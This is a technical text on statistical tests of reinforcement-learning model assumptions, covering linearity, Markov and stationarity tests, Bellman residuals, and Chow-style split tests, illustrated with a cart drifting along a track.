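The main demonstration of the linearity test uses the 8 × 8 Mountain Car grid of positions and velocities, with a uniformly random policy. The experimenters numbered the 192 state-action pairs from 0 to 191 and used a constant and bell curves spaced along that list as features. They set α to 0.01 and calculated L every 100 steps for up to 100,000 steps. Over 20 runs, L grew steadily with 3, 5 and 7 features, so they concluded that the MDP was not linear in any of the three feature sets.

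This shows only that the test can detect a very large violation. Even 7 features are very few for 192 pairs, and the bell curves treat pairs as similar if their numbers are close, whether or not the car behaves similarly in them. The experiment doesn't include a smaller violation or a linear version of the task.

The boundary is very high for a task of this size. With 192 pairs, its second term is 192 × 191 = 36,672 before the first step, while log(1/α) adds less than 5. An analyst could lower the boundary by leaving out the next action, whose probabilities are known from the policy. The same betting argument then applies to 64 possible next states instead of 192 next pairs, and the second term starts at 192 × 63 = 12,096.

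### Rare and missing visits

The theory assumes that the chain is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any pair to any other and doesn't return to pairs on a fixed cycle. Every pair then keeps coming up for as long as the test runs. A uniformly random policy in a simulator can satisfy this assumption, but the cart's policy doesn't, because it never pushes right at 6 and so the chain never reaches that pair. If the cart also moves back and forth on an exact schedule, its visits are periodic, which violates the assumption too. The analyst can drop the unvisited pairs, which add nothing to L however long the test runs, but the result then covers only the remaining pairs.

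*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* argues that the assumption is mild because a tiny chance of jumping to any pair makes any chain ergodic. This is true, but tiny chances lead to long waits. Suppose that the linear model gives some event at a certain pair a probability of 50%, when it really happens 95% of the time. The divergence is about 0.5. If the policy visits that pair once in a million steps and everything else is linear, D is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. For α = 0.05, the formula gives

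log(20) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 6 million steps,

or about six visits.

The wait is much longer with the full boundary, because the evidence from the rare pair has to exceed the allowance for chance at all the other pairs. If the task has 192 pairs and the policy spreads its other visits evenly, this takes over a million visits to the rare pair, or more than a trillion steps. An analyst who names the suspect pair and event in advance can test them alone. The same betting argument then needs about a dozen visits, or 12 million steps, provided that data from the other pairs have already determined what linearity predicts for the suspect pair. It therefore helps to decide beforehand which violations would be dangerous. Choosing the pair after looking at the data would invalidate the test's size.

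### A grid can break the Markov property

A rejection means the data don't fit a Markov chain with a fixed, linear transition table. The linearity assumption may have failed, but so may the assumption that the process is Markov or that the table is fixed.

Dividing a continuous state into cells can be enough to make the next recorded state depend on more than the current one. Suppose the cart moves 0.25 units per step and the analyst records only which one-unit section it is in. The cart always leaves a section after exactly four steps, but an analyst who looked only at the current section would estimate a 25% chance of leaving at each step. Predicting the next section correctly requires knowing how long ago the cart entered the current one, which the recorded state leaves out.

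The Kemeny-Snell theorem, set out in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), gives the condition for avoiding this. Merging the states of a finite Markov chain into cells gives another Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution, if and only if all states within a cell have the same probability of moving to every other cell. Continuous motion rarely meets this condition. *Mathematical, Thermodynamical, and Experimental Necessity for Coarse Graining Empirical Densities and Currents* (2021) shows that for a particle moving randomly in two dimensions, the direction and rate at which it leaves a grid square depend on the previous square and on where it entered.

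The Mountain Car grid has this problem too. Each cell is 0.225 wide in position, and the car moves at most 0.07 per step, so it needs several steps to cross one. The recorded pairs are therefore not a Markov chain, and the proof that the test limits false rejections doesn't strictly apply to them. The dynamics there probably violate linearity by enough that this doesn't matter, but it could matter in a closer case.

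Smaller cells reduce the problem, but halving them in both position and velocity increases the number of pairs from 192 to 768 and multiplies the starting value of the boundary by about 16. If the evidence against linearity per step shrinks steadily as the cells get smaller, the grid is probably the cause.

### Testing for hidden state

The Markov property also fails when the agent doesn't record something that affects what happens next. If the cart has momentum, its next position depends on its velocity, so position alone is not a complete state.

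*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of the Markov property, which holds when the past can't improve a prediction of the future made from the present state. The test trains one model to predict the next observation from the present one and another to reconstruct the previous observation and action from the present ones. It then multiplies the two models' errors. If the Markov property holds, the average product is zero.

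Suppose the cart coasts past position 3 equally often in each direction, moving 0.1 per step under the same push. If we know only that the cart is at 3, the best forward prediction (its next position) and the best backward prediction (its previous position) are both 3. When the cart is moving right, the forward error is 0.1 and the backward error is -0.1, and the signs are reversed when it is moving left. The product of the two errors is always -0.01, so its average isn't zero and the test can detect the missing velocity.

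The full test repeats this for many functions of the observations and for longer gaps in time, and takes the largest result. Under the Markov property, the average product stays at zero if *either* model is correct, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in the learned models. The test still misses some violations. Shi (2025) notes in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that certain kinds of dependence on the past give an average of zero for every choice of functions.

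When the test rejects, the analyst can add the previous observation and action to the state and test again, going back one more step each time until the test no longer rejects. Shi and colleagues applied this to eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The test rejected states covering one, two or three hours but did not reject four. Shi reports that a newer test, which controls false rejections better, gave the same result, with P values of 0.03 for three hours and 0.24 for four.

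If the test keeps rejecting however much history the analyst adds, a hidden state is the more likely explanation. In a simulated example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens for it hears it behind the wrong door 30% of the time. Shi and colleagues' test, run at the 10% significance level, rejected well over half the time in almost all settings, even with states that covered up to ten steps. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, the test rejected at about the intended 10% rate.

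Whether data reveal a hidden variable can depend on the policy that collected them. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) scores how much recent history reduces the error in predicting the next observation, from 0 for no help to 1 for a perfect prediction. One experiment hid the velocities in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy and 0.002 on data from a random one. Hiding the velocities cut the trained policy's reward from 500 to 43, and a policy that also received the two previous observations got back to 500. On-policy data were the better choice here, but a low score under one policy doesn't imply a low score under another.

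The score is at best a useful warning sign, because its error rates are unknown. When Mysore added increasingly correlated sensor noise to 16 combinations of task and learning method, the score should have risen in all of them, but it rose in 7 and fell in 8. The first stage of the method should remove only what the present state explains, but in the simpler tasks it also removed much of the pattern in the noise.

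### Testing for change over time

The third possibility is that the environment was not stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities or rewards changed while the agent was collecting data. If the cart's wheels wear down, the drift may follow a straight line each week but with a different slope, so a single table for all the weeks may not fit any linear model.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests for change over time by comparing estimates from before and after each possible change point. The test takes the largest difference and uses simulation to work out how large it could be by chance. It can detect gradual changes as well as sudden ones. One example in the paper is a phone app that prompts junior doctors to be more active, who may respond less as they get used to the prompts.

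This test compares estimates of the optimal value function, the value of each state and action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. It can miss a change in the dynamics that leaves those values the same, and such a change could still distort a test of linearity. Li and colleagues leave testing the transitions themselves to future work. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows how to monitor for a change in transition probabilities, though its worked example has only two states. It uses the same kind of betting argument as the linearity test, restarted at each possible time of change.

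*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that passive monitoring can also miss a hidden change because the data contain no information about it. If the rail warps beyond 6, the cart's usual trips will not reveal it.

It is hard to separate hidden state from change over time, because the Markov tests assume that the environment is stationary, while Li and colleagues' stationarity test assumes the Markov property. Suppose that the sensor's offset rises as it warms up. Past readings then help to predict the next one, since they indicate how warm the sensor is, so a Markov test may reject. A stationarity test may also reject because of the same missing variable, the sensor's temperature.

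The analyst can add the suspected variable, such as velocity, temperature or time since the start, to the state and repeat the linearity test. If the rejection disappears, that variable is a plausible cause, but the test may instead have lost power because a larger state means fewer visits per pair. Rerunning the test on a shorter stretch of time with the original state helps to distinguish the explanations. If a straight line fits each hour but not the whole day, that suggests a change over time, while a curve that has the same shape every hour is much better evidence against linearity. Each extra test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which can reach 15% for three tests at the 5% level.

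### Correlated errors and the effective sample

Records from a single run are never independent, since each state leads to the next. This dependence does little harm to the regression if the errors can't be predicted from earlier records. Shi explains that under the Markov assumption, the statistics in the Markov tests are sums of terms whose expected value is zero given everything that came before, and that such sums behave much like sums of independent terms. So although the cart's position at one moment closely predicts its position at the next, the standard error of 0.00074 is still right if each sensor error is unpredictable from the earlier records.

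Dependence between states does affect how long the agent takes to cover the visited region. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* measures this dependence with a number γ between 0 and 1, which equals 1 when each state is independent of the one before and is close to 0 when the starting state affects the chain for a long time. Under the paper's bound, the number of steps needed for visit frequencies to get close to their long-run values is roughly proportional to 1/γ, so a chain with γ = 0.01 may need about 100 times as many steps as independent draws would.

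If the sensor errors are themselves correlated, the regression's standard errors are wrong. Suppose that neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, which halves with each further step, and that the cart moves slowly enough for its position to change little in the meantime. The effective number of readings is then approximately

n(1 - ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 800 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 267.

The true standard error of c is about 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence. An analyst who ignores this will reject a straight line about 26% of the time instead of 5%. Using the correct standard error brings that rate back to 5% but raises the smallest detectable coefficient from 0.0021 to 0.0036. A curve of that size adds about 0.16 to the drift at 9, for a total of 1.06, so the test may now miss some quadratic curves that would put the cart in danger.

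The analyst can estimate the correlation from the regression's residuals (the gaps between the readings and the fitted line), taken in the order of the readings. Alternatively, the analyst can recalculate c many times, each time on a random selection of complete trips along the track, and use the spread of the results as the standard error. Keeping each trip whole preserves the correlation within it, so this method doesn't require a formula for how the errors are related, but it is valid only if errors on different trips are independent.

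## Testing value functions with Bellman residuals

A safety argument can tolerate nonlinear dynamics if it needs only the value function to be linear. The usual test of a value function relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state and action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. If Q is an estimate of a policy's value function, each recorded step has an observed residual

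δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) - Q(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. The Bellman residual is the average of δ over all the rewards and next states that could follow (s, a). It is zero everywhere for the policy's true value function and for no other bounded function.

### Why squared residuals mislead

Positive and negative residuals can cancel out when averaged, so analysts often average their squares instead. Suppose an episode lasts one step and pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. The correct value is 0.5, but every observed residual is 0.5 or -0.5, so the mean squared residual is 0.25. In a second task, the reward is always 0.5 and the estimate is 0.8, so the estimate is wrong by 0.3 and the mean squared residual is 0.09. An analyst who accepts anything below 0.1 would reject the correct function and accept the wrong one.

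The cause is random variation in the reward and the next state. Feng, Li and Liu (2019), in *A Kernel Loss for Solving the Bellman Equation*, split the expected square into two parts:

E[δ²] = (Bellman residual)² + Var(r + γQ(s′, a′)),

where both the mean and the variance are for a given state and action. The second part is zero only if the outcome is certain. More records give a better estimate of the total but do nothing to separate the two parts.

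Comparing candidates within a single environment doesn't solve the problem, because the variance depends on Q. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal chance, B then pays 1 and C pays 0, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Their squared residuals total 0.25 per episode, all from the step out of A. If we change B to 0.75 and C to 0.25, the total falls to 0.125. The wrong function scores better because its values for B and C are closer together.

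### A published residual test

Steier proposes a residual test for practitioners who want to check whether their features suit a task with H steps and no discounting. It has five steps:

1. Collect episodes with a random or otherwise diverse policy and set some of them aside.
2. Starting from the last step and working backwards, fit a linear function f_h of the features to the targets r + max f_{h+1}(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′. The fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls weights towards zero.
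3. Calculate the gap between f_h and its target on each held-out record.
4. Average the squared gaps separately for each step h.
5. Pass the features if every average is at most ε², where ε is the error the practitioner will accept.

The test compares raw squared residuals with a threshold, so with ε² = 0.1 it rejects any features in the coin-flip task. Steier also interprets averages that are small at late steps and large at early ones as a failure of Bellman completeness, and averages that are large at every step as a failure of realizability. But noise alone can produce the first pattern. Suppose a position x changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of ten steps, the reward is x, and there is only one action. With the features 1 and x, realizability and completeness both hold exactly. The value at step h is (11 - h)x, so the random movement matters more when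 more steps remain. The mean squared residual is 0 at the last step and 0.81 at the first.

On-policy data cause a different problem in step 2, because the maximum includes actions that the policy never takes. Suppose every action in a ten-step task gives a reward of -1, so the total from the start is always -10. The recorded policy always takes the same action in a given state, and each state-action pair has its own feature. Ridge regression gives every untried pair a value of exactly 0. The recorded actions have negative values, so the maximum at every next state is the 0 assigned to an untried action. Every target is then -1, the fitted function predicts almost exactly -1, and the residuals are close to zero. The features pass the test even though the recorded action at the start gets a value of about -1 instead of -10. Held-out records can't reveal the mistake because the untried actions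 are missing from them too.

Steier's random policy avoids this in a simulator. An analyst restricted to on-policy data can replace the maximum with the value of the action the policy took next. The calculation then uses only state-action pairs like those in the data, but it tests the value function of the current policy rather than that of the best policy.

Passing the test would not establish completeness either. With unlimited data on every action and no noise, the averages are all zero exactly when the optimal value function is linear at every step. At the last step, the target is the reward. If it is linear, f_H equals the true optimal value, so the target one step earlier is also a true optimal value, and so on back to the start. The procedure therefore checks the backups of only one sequence of functions, while completeness requires the backup of every linear function to be linear.

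### Removing the noise from the square

The oldest fix uses two independent outcomes of the same state and action. The product of their residuals equals the squared Bellman residual on average, because the noise in the two outcomes is independent and averages out. In the coin-flip task, the product for the correct value of 0.5 is 0.25 when the two flips agree and -0.25 when they differ, which averages to zero. For an estimate of 0.8, the average is 0.09, the square of the true error.

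This is called double sampling. A simulator can return to a state and draw a second outcome, but a cart on a continuous track will almost never revisit exactly the same position. In a task with few states, the records may contain many visits to the same state-action pair. With m visits, averaging the products of residuals over every two distinct visits gives the squared mean of the residuals minus their sample variance divided by m, which corrects for the noise.

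A second repair estimates the noise with another regression. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe an estimator from earlier work that uses a second class of functions, G. With targets y = r + γQ(s′, a′), it is

max over g in G of { mean of (Q - y)² - mean of (g - y)² }.

The best possible g predicts the average target for each state and action, so its mean squared error is only the noise. Subtracting this error leaves the squared Bellman residual. In the example with states A, B and C, the correct function now scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.0625 per episode.

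The result then depends on the choice of G. If G can fit each record exactly, the second mean is zero and the noise remains. If G is too simple, it misses real errors. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that choosing G creates another unsolved model selection problem. However, the targets in this regression stay fixed for a given Q, so an analyst can compare candidate classes by their prediction error on held-out data. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues do this in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), with a method called Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV). They fit the average target on 80% of the trajectories and measure how far Q is from that fit on the other 20%. Liu and colleagues' method fits the residual δ instead of the target. In four simulated tasks, it needed fewer episodes than SBV to make equally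 good choices, probably because residuals near zero are easier to predict.

For a test of linearity, G must contain functions outside the linear class being tested. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to fit Q, chooses the weights so that the residuals have zero average product with every feature. No linear combination of those features can then predict the residuals, so a G limited to such combinations gives an estimated error of zero whether or not the true value function is linear. To detect curvature in the cart's values, G needs at least an x² term. Held-out error is again an imperfect guide for choosing G, since it may favour a G without x² when the curvature is small compared with the noise. The test would then miss curvature that matters at 9.

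### The kernel Bellman statistic

The third repair pairs each record with others nearby. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, use

L̂(Q) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the state-action pair in record i and K is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. They use the Gaussian kernel, exp(-distance²/h²), which equals 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how fast it falls.

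When i and j are different records, the noise in their residuals averages out of the product, much as in double sampling, leaving the product of the Bellman residuals at two similar states. The squares with i = j still contain noise, but they make up only n of the n² terms. In the coin-flip task, all records have the same starting state, so K is always 1 and L̂ is the square of the average residual. With 800 episodes, L̂ averages 0.0003 for the correct value and about 0.09 for a value wrong by 0.3.

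As the amount of data grows, L̂ approaches a limit L that is zero only if the Bellman residual is zero throughout the visited region. The policy's next state and action also lie in that region, so if L is zero, Q is correct there, though it may be wrong elsewhere.

To turn this into a test, the analyst needs to know how large L̂ could be by chance. For n independent records, with n even, Feng, Ren and colleagues prove that L̂ differs from L by at least

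λ = 2ℓ [ ((n - 1)/n) √(log(2/α)/n) + 1/n ]

with probability at most α. Here ℓ is the largest possible size of a single term δᵢK(xᵢ, xⱼ)δⱼ. For the policy's true value function, ℓ = 4K_max r_max²/(1 - γ)² is large enough if no reward exceeds r_max in size and the kernel never exceeds K_max.

If the class F contains the true value function, some Q in F should have a statistic L̂(Q) of at most λ. The test minimizes L̂(Q) over F and rejects realizability if the minimum exceeds λ. It rejects a true assumption with probability at most α. When the functions in F are linear in a list of features, L̂ is quadratic in the weights, so the minimum is easy to find.

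Feng, Ren and colleagues originally used the bound to calculate a confidence interval for a policy's expected reward. They assumed realizability and computed the interval from all the functions with L̂ ≤ λ. In two simulated control tasks, using fewer features gave narrower intervals but raised the risk that the class left out the true function. A narrow interval is therefore poor evidence that the features are adequate.

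The bound gives an extremely weak test of realizability. If rewards have size at most 1, γ = 0.9, K_max = 1 and α = 0.05, then ℓ = 400, and λ is about 55 with 800 records. Every linear class contains the zero function, whose residuals are just the rewards, so its statistic can't exceed 1. The test therefore can't reject any linear class until λ falls below 1, which takes about 2.4 million records.

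For the true value function, Feng, Ren and colleagues extend a version of their bound to dependent state-action pairs, but their proof assumes that the outcomes are independent once all the pairs are known. This assumption generally fails in a single run, because each pair reveals the next state from the step before. In *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) instead use a martingale argument that requires only that each outcome follow the environment's probabilities given everything recorded up to that point. They describe the resulting confidence bounds as an order of magnitude tighter.

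A standard martingale inequality gives a tighter threshold of 2ℓ log(2/α)/n, which is 3.7 with 800 records and falls below 1 at about 3,000. A threshold below 1 makes rejection possible but does not guarantee it. Feng and colleagues (2019) suggest using methods from kernel hypothesis testing to build a properly calibrated test of whether a given function is the true value function, but leave this to future work. To test a whole class of functions, the threshold would also have to account for choosing the weights on the same data.

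The choice of kernel also matters. The 2019 paper shows that with a kernel made from the features, K(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), the minimum is the temporal-difference solution. Its statistic is normally zero, so again the test could never reject. A Gaussian kernel avoids this but gives most weight to residuals that vary smoothly. A wide bandwidth can hide an error confined to a short stretch of track, while a narrow one leaves few nearby records to average out the noise.

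### Regressing observed returns on the features

On-policy data allow a much simpler test. The return from a recorded step is the total discounted reward from then on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because the agent kept following the policy, the expected return from (s, a) is the policy's value there. The analyst can regress the returns on the features plus extra terms such as x², and test whether the extra coefficients are zero, as in the test for curvature in the drift. This requires neither a second function class nor Bellman completeness, and noise in the returns doesn't bias the coefficients.

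Suppose the cart's operators want to know the total future drift, so the reward is the drift at each step. The cart moves 0.1 per step, γ is 0.9, and the features are 1, x and the direction of travel. The mean drift is exactly 0.1x. Far from the turning points, the value is x + 0.9 when the cart is moving right and x - 0.9 when it is moving left. But a cart approaching 6 will soon turn back, which lowers its future drift. Its value is 0.22 below x + 0.9 two units before the turn and 0.63 below one unit before. With enough data and a feature that captures this bend, the regression will reject a linear value function even though the mean drift is linear. This rejection is correct because the value function depends on the policy as well as the track.

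For the same reason, a pass does not show that the optimal value function is linear. Suppose a left push earns x, a right push earns x², and the episode ends after one push. A policy that always pushes left gets returns exactly linear in x. The optimal value is the larger of x and x², which has a corner at x = 1. Data from this policy cannot show that corner because they include no right pushes.

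The analyst also has to handle runs that stop before the remaining discounted rewards become negligible. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and γ is 0.9, ignoring rewards after the first 66 steps changes a return by less than 0.01. The regression should exclude starting points fewer than 66 steps from the end of an unfinished run.

Successive returns share most of their rewards, so their errors are strongly correlated. When independent sensor errors are the only noise, the correlation between returns k steps apart is γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the correction for correlated errors from the previous section reduces 800 returns to an effective 42, provided that the cart's position changes slowly. Each return is also noisier than a single reading, and together these effects multiply the standard error by 10. The test may not lose power, though, because if the cart moves slowly enough, a curve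 in the drift makes a curve about ten times as large in the value function. But treating the 800 returns as independent would make the test reject far too often, so resampling whole trips is safer.

### Testing completeness separately

To test completeness, the analyst picks a function f from the class, calculates r + γf(s′, a′) for each record, and checks whether the average of this target is linear in the features. Because f is fixed in advance, an ordinary regression with extra features is enough, without double sampling.

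For one policy's backups, a short list of regressions covers the entire linear class. The backup of w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d is

E[r] + γ(w₁E[φ₁(s′, a′)] + … + w_dE[φ_d(s′, a′)]),

with every average taken for a given (s, a). This is linear for all weights exactly when the mean reward and the expected next value of each feature are linear. The analyst therefore needs d + 1 regressions, each run at a level of 0.05/(d + 1) to keep the overall chance of a false rejection at no more than 5%. No such list works for backups that use the best next action, because a maximum doesn't split into one term per feature.

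In the cart example, the mean reward is 0.1x and the next position is x plus or minus 0.1, depending on direction, so both are linear. The next direction is the same as the current one except at a turn. Completeness therefore fails on only about one step in 80, and only the regression for the next direction can detect this. The analyst learns much more about how to repair the features from that regression than from the return regression, because the bend in the values extends over several units of track.

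If the class is complete for one policy's backups throughout the visited region, it also contains that policy's value function there, because repeated backups stay in the class and approach the true value function. Rejecting realizability therefore also rejects this kind of completeness, but the reverse does not hold. In the earlier example of two actions that are both worth 1 but give their rewards at different times, the return regression should pass and the reward regression should reject.

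Which result matters depends on the guarantee. The confidence intervals of Feng, Ren and colleagues need realizability but not completeness. Some pessimistic methods need completeness, but only under the data distribution. Bellman-consistent pessimism, for example, keeps every function in the class whose estimated residual is small and gives each policy the lowest value that any of them allows. It estimates the residual by subtracting the noise, as above, with the class itself as G. For this to work, the class must represent the backups of every policy under consideration, not only the current one, at the recorded pairs but not elsewhere. Realizability must still hold beyond the data. Other pessimistic guarantees, including those for linear MDPs, assume that backups are linear everywhere.

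Using the same class for both purposes makes sense in a method that already assumes completeness, but it would make a test of completeness circular.

### Can a small residual hide a large value error?

Even without noise, the Bellman residual can be a poor measure of a value function's accuracy. If an estimate is too high by the same amount c everywhere, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel, leaving a residual of size (1 - γ)c. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 100 everywhere has a residual of only 1.

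Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used simulated robots with deterministic physics and a deterministic policy, so they could calculate Bellman residuals exactly. They compared three ways of training a neural network to predict values. The first minimises the squared residual. The second, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fits the network to the reward plus the discounted value from an earlier version of itself. The third, Monte Carlo, fits observed returns, as in the regression above. On one on-policy trajectory of 1,000 steps from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the average absolute errors were:

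| Training method | Bellman residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The ranking by residual is the exact reverse of the ranking by value error. The trajectory contained every relevant transition, so missing data can't explain the result, and neither can noise.

The mismatch between residual and value error was less extreme with a million on-policy transitions. For a simulated humanoid, residual minimisation had a mean squared residual of 1.11 and a value error of 6% of the average true value, while fitted Q-evaluation had a residual of 45.58 and a value error of 2%. When the data instead came from a policy with a lot of added randomness, residual minimisation had a mean squared residual of 0.07 and a value error of 63%.

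Much of that last result is due to missing transitions. Suppose the data contain only one transition, from one state to another with a reward of 0, and all true values are 0. If the estimated values are C for the first state and C/γ for the second, the residual is exactly zero, however large C is. On-policy data have the same gap wherever a run stops before the episode ends, because they contain no transition out of the last state reached.

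Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that if the Bellman residual is at most ε in absolute value at every state and action, the value error is at most ε/(1 - γ). To guarantee a value error of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99, an analyst would therefore have to show that the residual is at most 0.001 everywhere. On-policy data can support this only for the region the policy visits, but that is enough to bound the error in the policy's values there, because the policy stays inside that region.

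Keeping the signs of the residuals avoids the cancellation problem. Adding up the discounted residuals along a complete run gives

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G - Q(s₀, a₀),

because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an estimate that is too high by 100, the small residuals add up to -100. The sum is also the error of Q as a prediction of the observed return, so this corrected use of residuals leads back to the return regression. Fujimoto and colleagues derive the same relationship for expected values, and note that it makes exact value errors computable from on-policy data.

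### When residuals can select a policy

Zitovsky and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on residuals too soon. They attribute the earlier failures to noisy estimates, data with too little variety, and sets of candidates that all had large residuals. Unlike Fujimoto and colleagues, they want to choose a good policy from fixed data, so they measure residuals against the *optimal* Bellman equation, which takes a maximum over actions.

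The Bellman residual provably bounds a value function's error if every state-action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the data. The root-mean-square value error is then at most the root-mean-square residual divided by (1 - γ)√ψ. If the data cover 192 pairs evenly and γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 guarantees only that the value error is below about 14. If the policy never takes some action in some state, ψ is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

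An experiment with four states illustrates the third reason for failure. Among the candidates with large residuals, the one with the smallest residual earned a return of 0.185, while the best earned 0.953. When the researchers added candidates with small residuals, the highest-ranked candidates were nearly optimal.

The main experiment in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* used 12 datasets from four Atari video games. Each had 10 million transitions for training and 2.5 million for validation, and the researchers trained 100 candidate value functions on each. They compared SBV with three alternatives: the raw squared residual, fitted Q-evaluation, and importance sampling, which reweights recorded returns to resemble those of another policy. The scores below give the average return of each method's top five choices, on a scale where 0% is the worst five available and 100%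 the best five:

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Raw squared residual | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

Removing the noise helped in every game. The comparison with fitted Q-evaluation is weaker because that method required so much computation that it was run on only one dataset per game. Its results also depend heavily on settings that are hard to choose without trying policies out.

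These results are consistent with the robot experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues had no noise to remove, so SBV's correction would not have changed their rankings. Zitovsky and colleagues had varied data and some candidates with small residuals. Choosing a good policy also doesn't require accurate values, since multiplying every value by 100, for example, leaves the best action in each state unchanged.

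Liu and colleagues use that example to show how residuals can select the wrong policy. A function equal to 100 times the optimal values leads to perfect choices but has a huge residual, so the method would prefer a roughly correct function with a worse policy. Selection works if the candidates include a function with a small residual and the data cover both the candidate policies and an optimal one. Under these conditions, the loss from choosing by residual is at most

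2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est)).

C is the largest factor by which any of those policies visits a pair more often than the data-gathering policy does. ε_sub is the smallest mean squared residual among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in estimating residuals. More data reduce only ε_est. With H = 10, C = 4 and a total error of 0.01, the bound is 4, while the total reward in such a task might be at most 10.

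The conditions are hard to meet. For Breakout and Seaquest, Liu and colleagues sampled 1 million transitions from different stages of learning, used half to train candidates and half to choose among them, and repeated this with five random seeds. Neither their residual method, nor fitted Q-evaluation, nor a combination of the two consistently beat choosing at random. In Breakout, the residual method tended to pick functions from early in training, probably because their values were still small and small values have small residuals. The kernel test has the same problem with the zero function.

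On-policy data fail the coverage condition for almost any choice that matters. The cart's policy never pushes right at 6, so C is infinite for any candidate policy that does. Residuals can help check the values of the policy that turns back, but they give no sound basis for preferring a policy that continues to 9.

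## Checking whether a model fitted in one region predicts another

Checking the prediction at 9 requires sending the cart there, but the analyst can test the same kind of prediction inside the visited region by fitting a line to one stretch of track and using it to predict the drift on another. Unlike the test for an x² term, this doesn't require a guess about the shape of the curve.

### Fitting on one side and predicting the other

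The analyst first divides the visited region in two, using the recorded positions but not the drift readings. They then fit the model on one side, predict the readings on the other, and compare the average prediction error with what sensor noise alone could produce. An analyst who has already seen the readings can place the cut where noise looks most like a bend, and the test will then reject relationships that are in fact linear more than 5% of the time.

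For the cart, suppose the analyst fits drift = a + bx to the 400 readings between -2 and 2, then predicts the average of the 400 readings between 2 and 6. If the drift really is linear, the standard error of the difference is

0.1 × √(1/400 + 4²/(400 × 4/3) + 1/400) ≈ 0.019.

The first term under the square root comes from uncertainty about the line's height at 0, the middle of the fitted stretch. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, multiplied by the 4 units from there to the middle of the held-out stretch (4/3 is the variance of the fitted positions). The third is the noise in the held-out average. The slope term makes up about 86% of the total, so extra readings between 2 and 6 would hardly reduce the total.

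A test at the 5% significance level has 80% power to detect a gap of 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.052. If the slope changes at 2, the held-out readings are on average 2 units past the change, so the smallest change in slope the test can detect with that power is about 0.026.

### The Chow test

The classical form of this check is the Chow test, which asks whether two sets of data have the same regression coefficients. The analyst fits one line to all the readings and then a separate line to each side. If S is the sum of squared errors from the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate lines, k is the number of coefficients in each line and n is the number of readings, the statistic is

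F = [(S - S₁ - S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n - 2k)].

Separate lines always fit at least as well as a single line, so F compares the improvement with what noise alone would produce. With k = 2 and n = 800, a test at the 5% level rejects the single line when F exceeds about 3.0.

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gives a test of whether new observations belong to an already estimated regression. With one new observation, the test checks whether it falls inside the regression's prediction interval. When there are more new observations than coefficients, the analyst can fit a second regression to them and compare the two, as above. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy variables and predictive tests*, gives a convenient way to test new observations one at a time. Each gets its own extra variable, equal to 1 for that observation and 0 for all others, and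 the variable's coefficient is the prediction error. This method would be useful if the cart had overshot to 6.5 once, giving a single reading there.

The Chow test is more sensitive than the average error because it also uses the slope within the held-out stretch. The table compares both with the test for x². Each entry is the smallest violation that the test detects with 80% power. The size of a violation is the amount by which the drift at 9 exceeds the prediction from a line fitted to all 800 readings.

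| Violation | Test for x² | Average error, cut at 2 | Chow test, cut at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² term | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Change of slope at 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cubic bend around 2 | Almost never detects it | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The x² test does better on the first two shapes, even though a sudden change of slope isn't a quadratic curve. Both split tests can detect a large enough cubic bend. The x³ test is more sensitive to that shape, but the analyst would have to think of using it in advance. It makes sense to run the x² test and the Chow test together, each at the 2.5% level.

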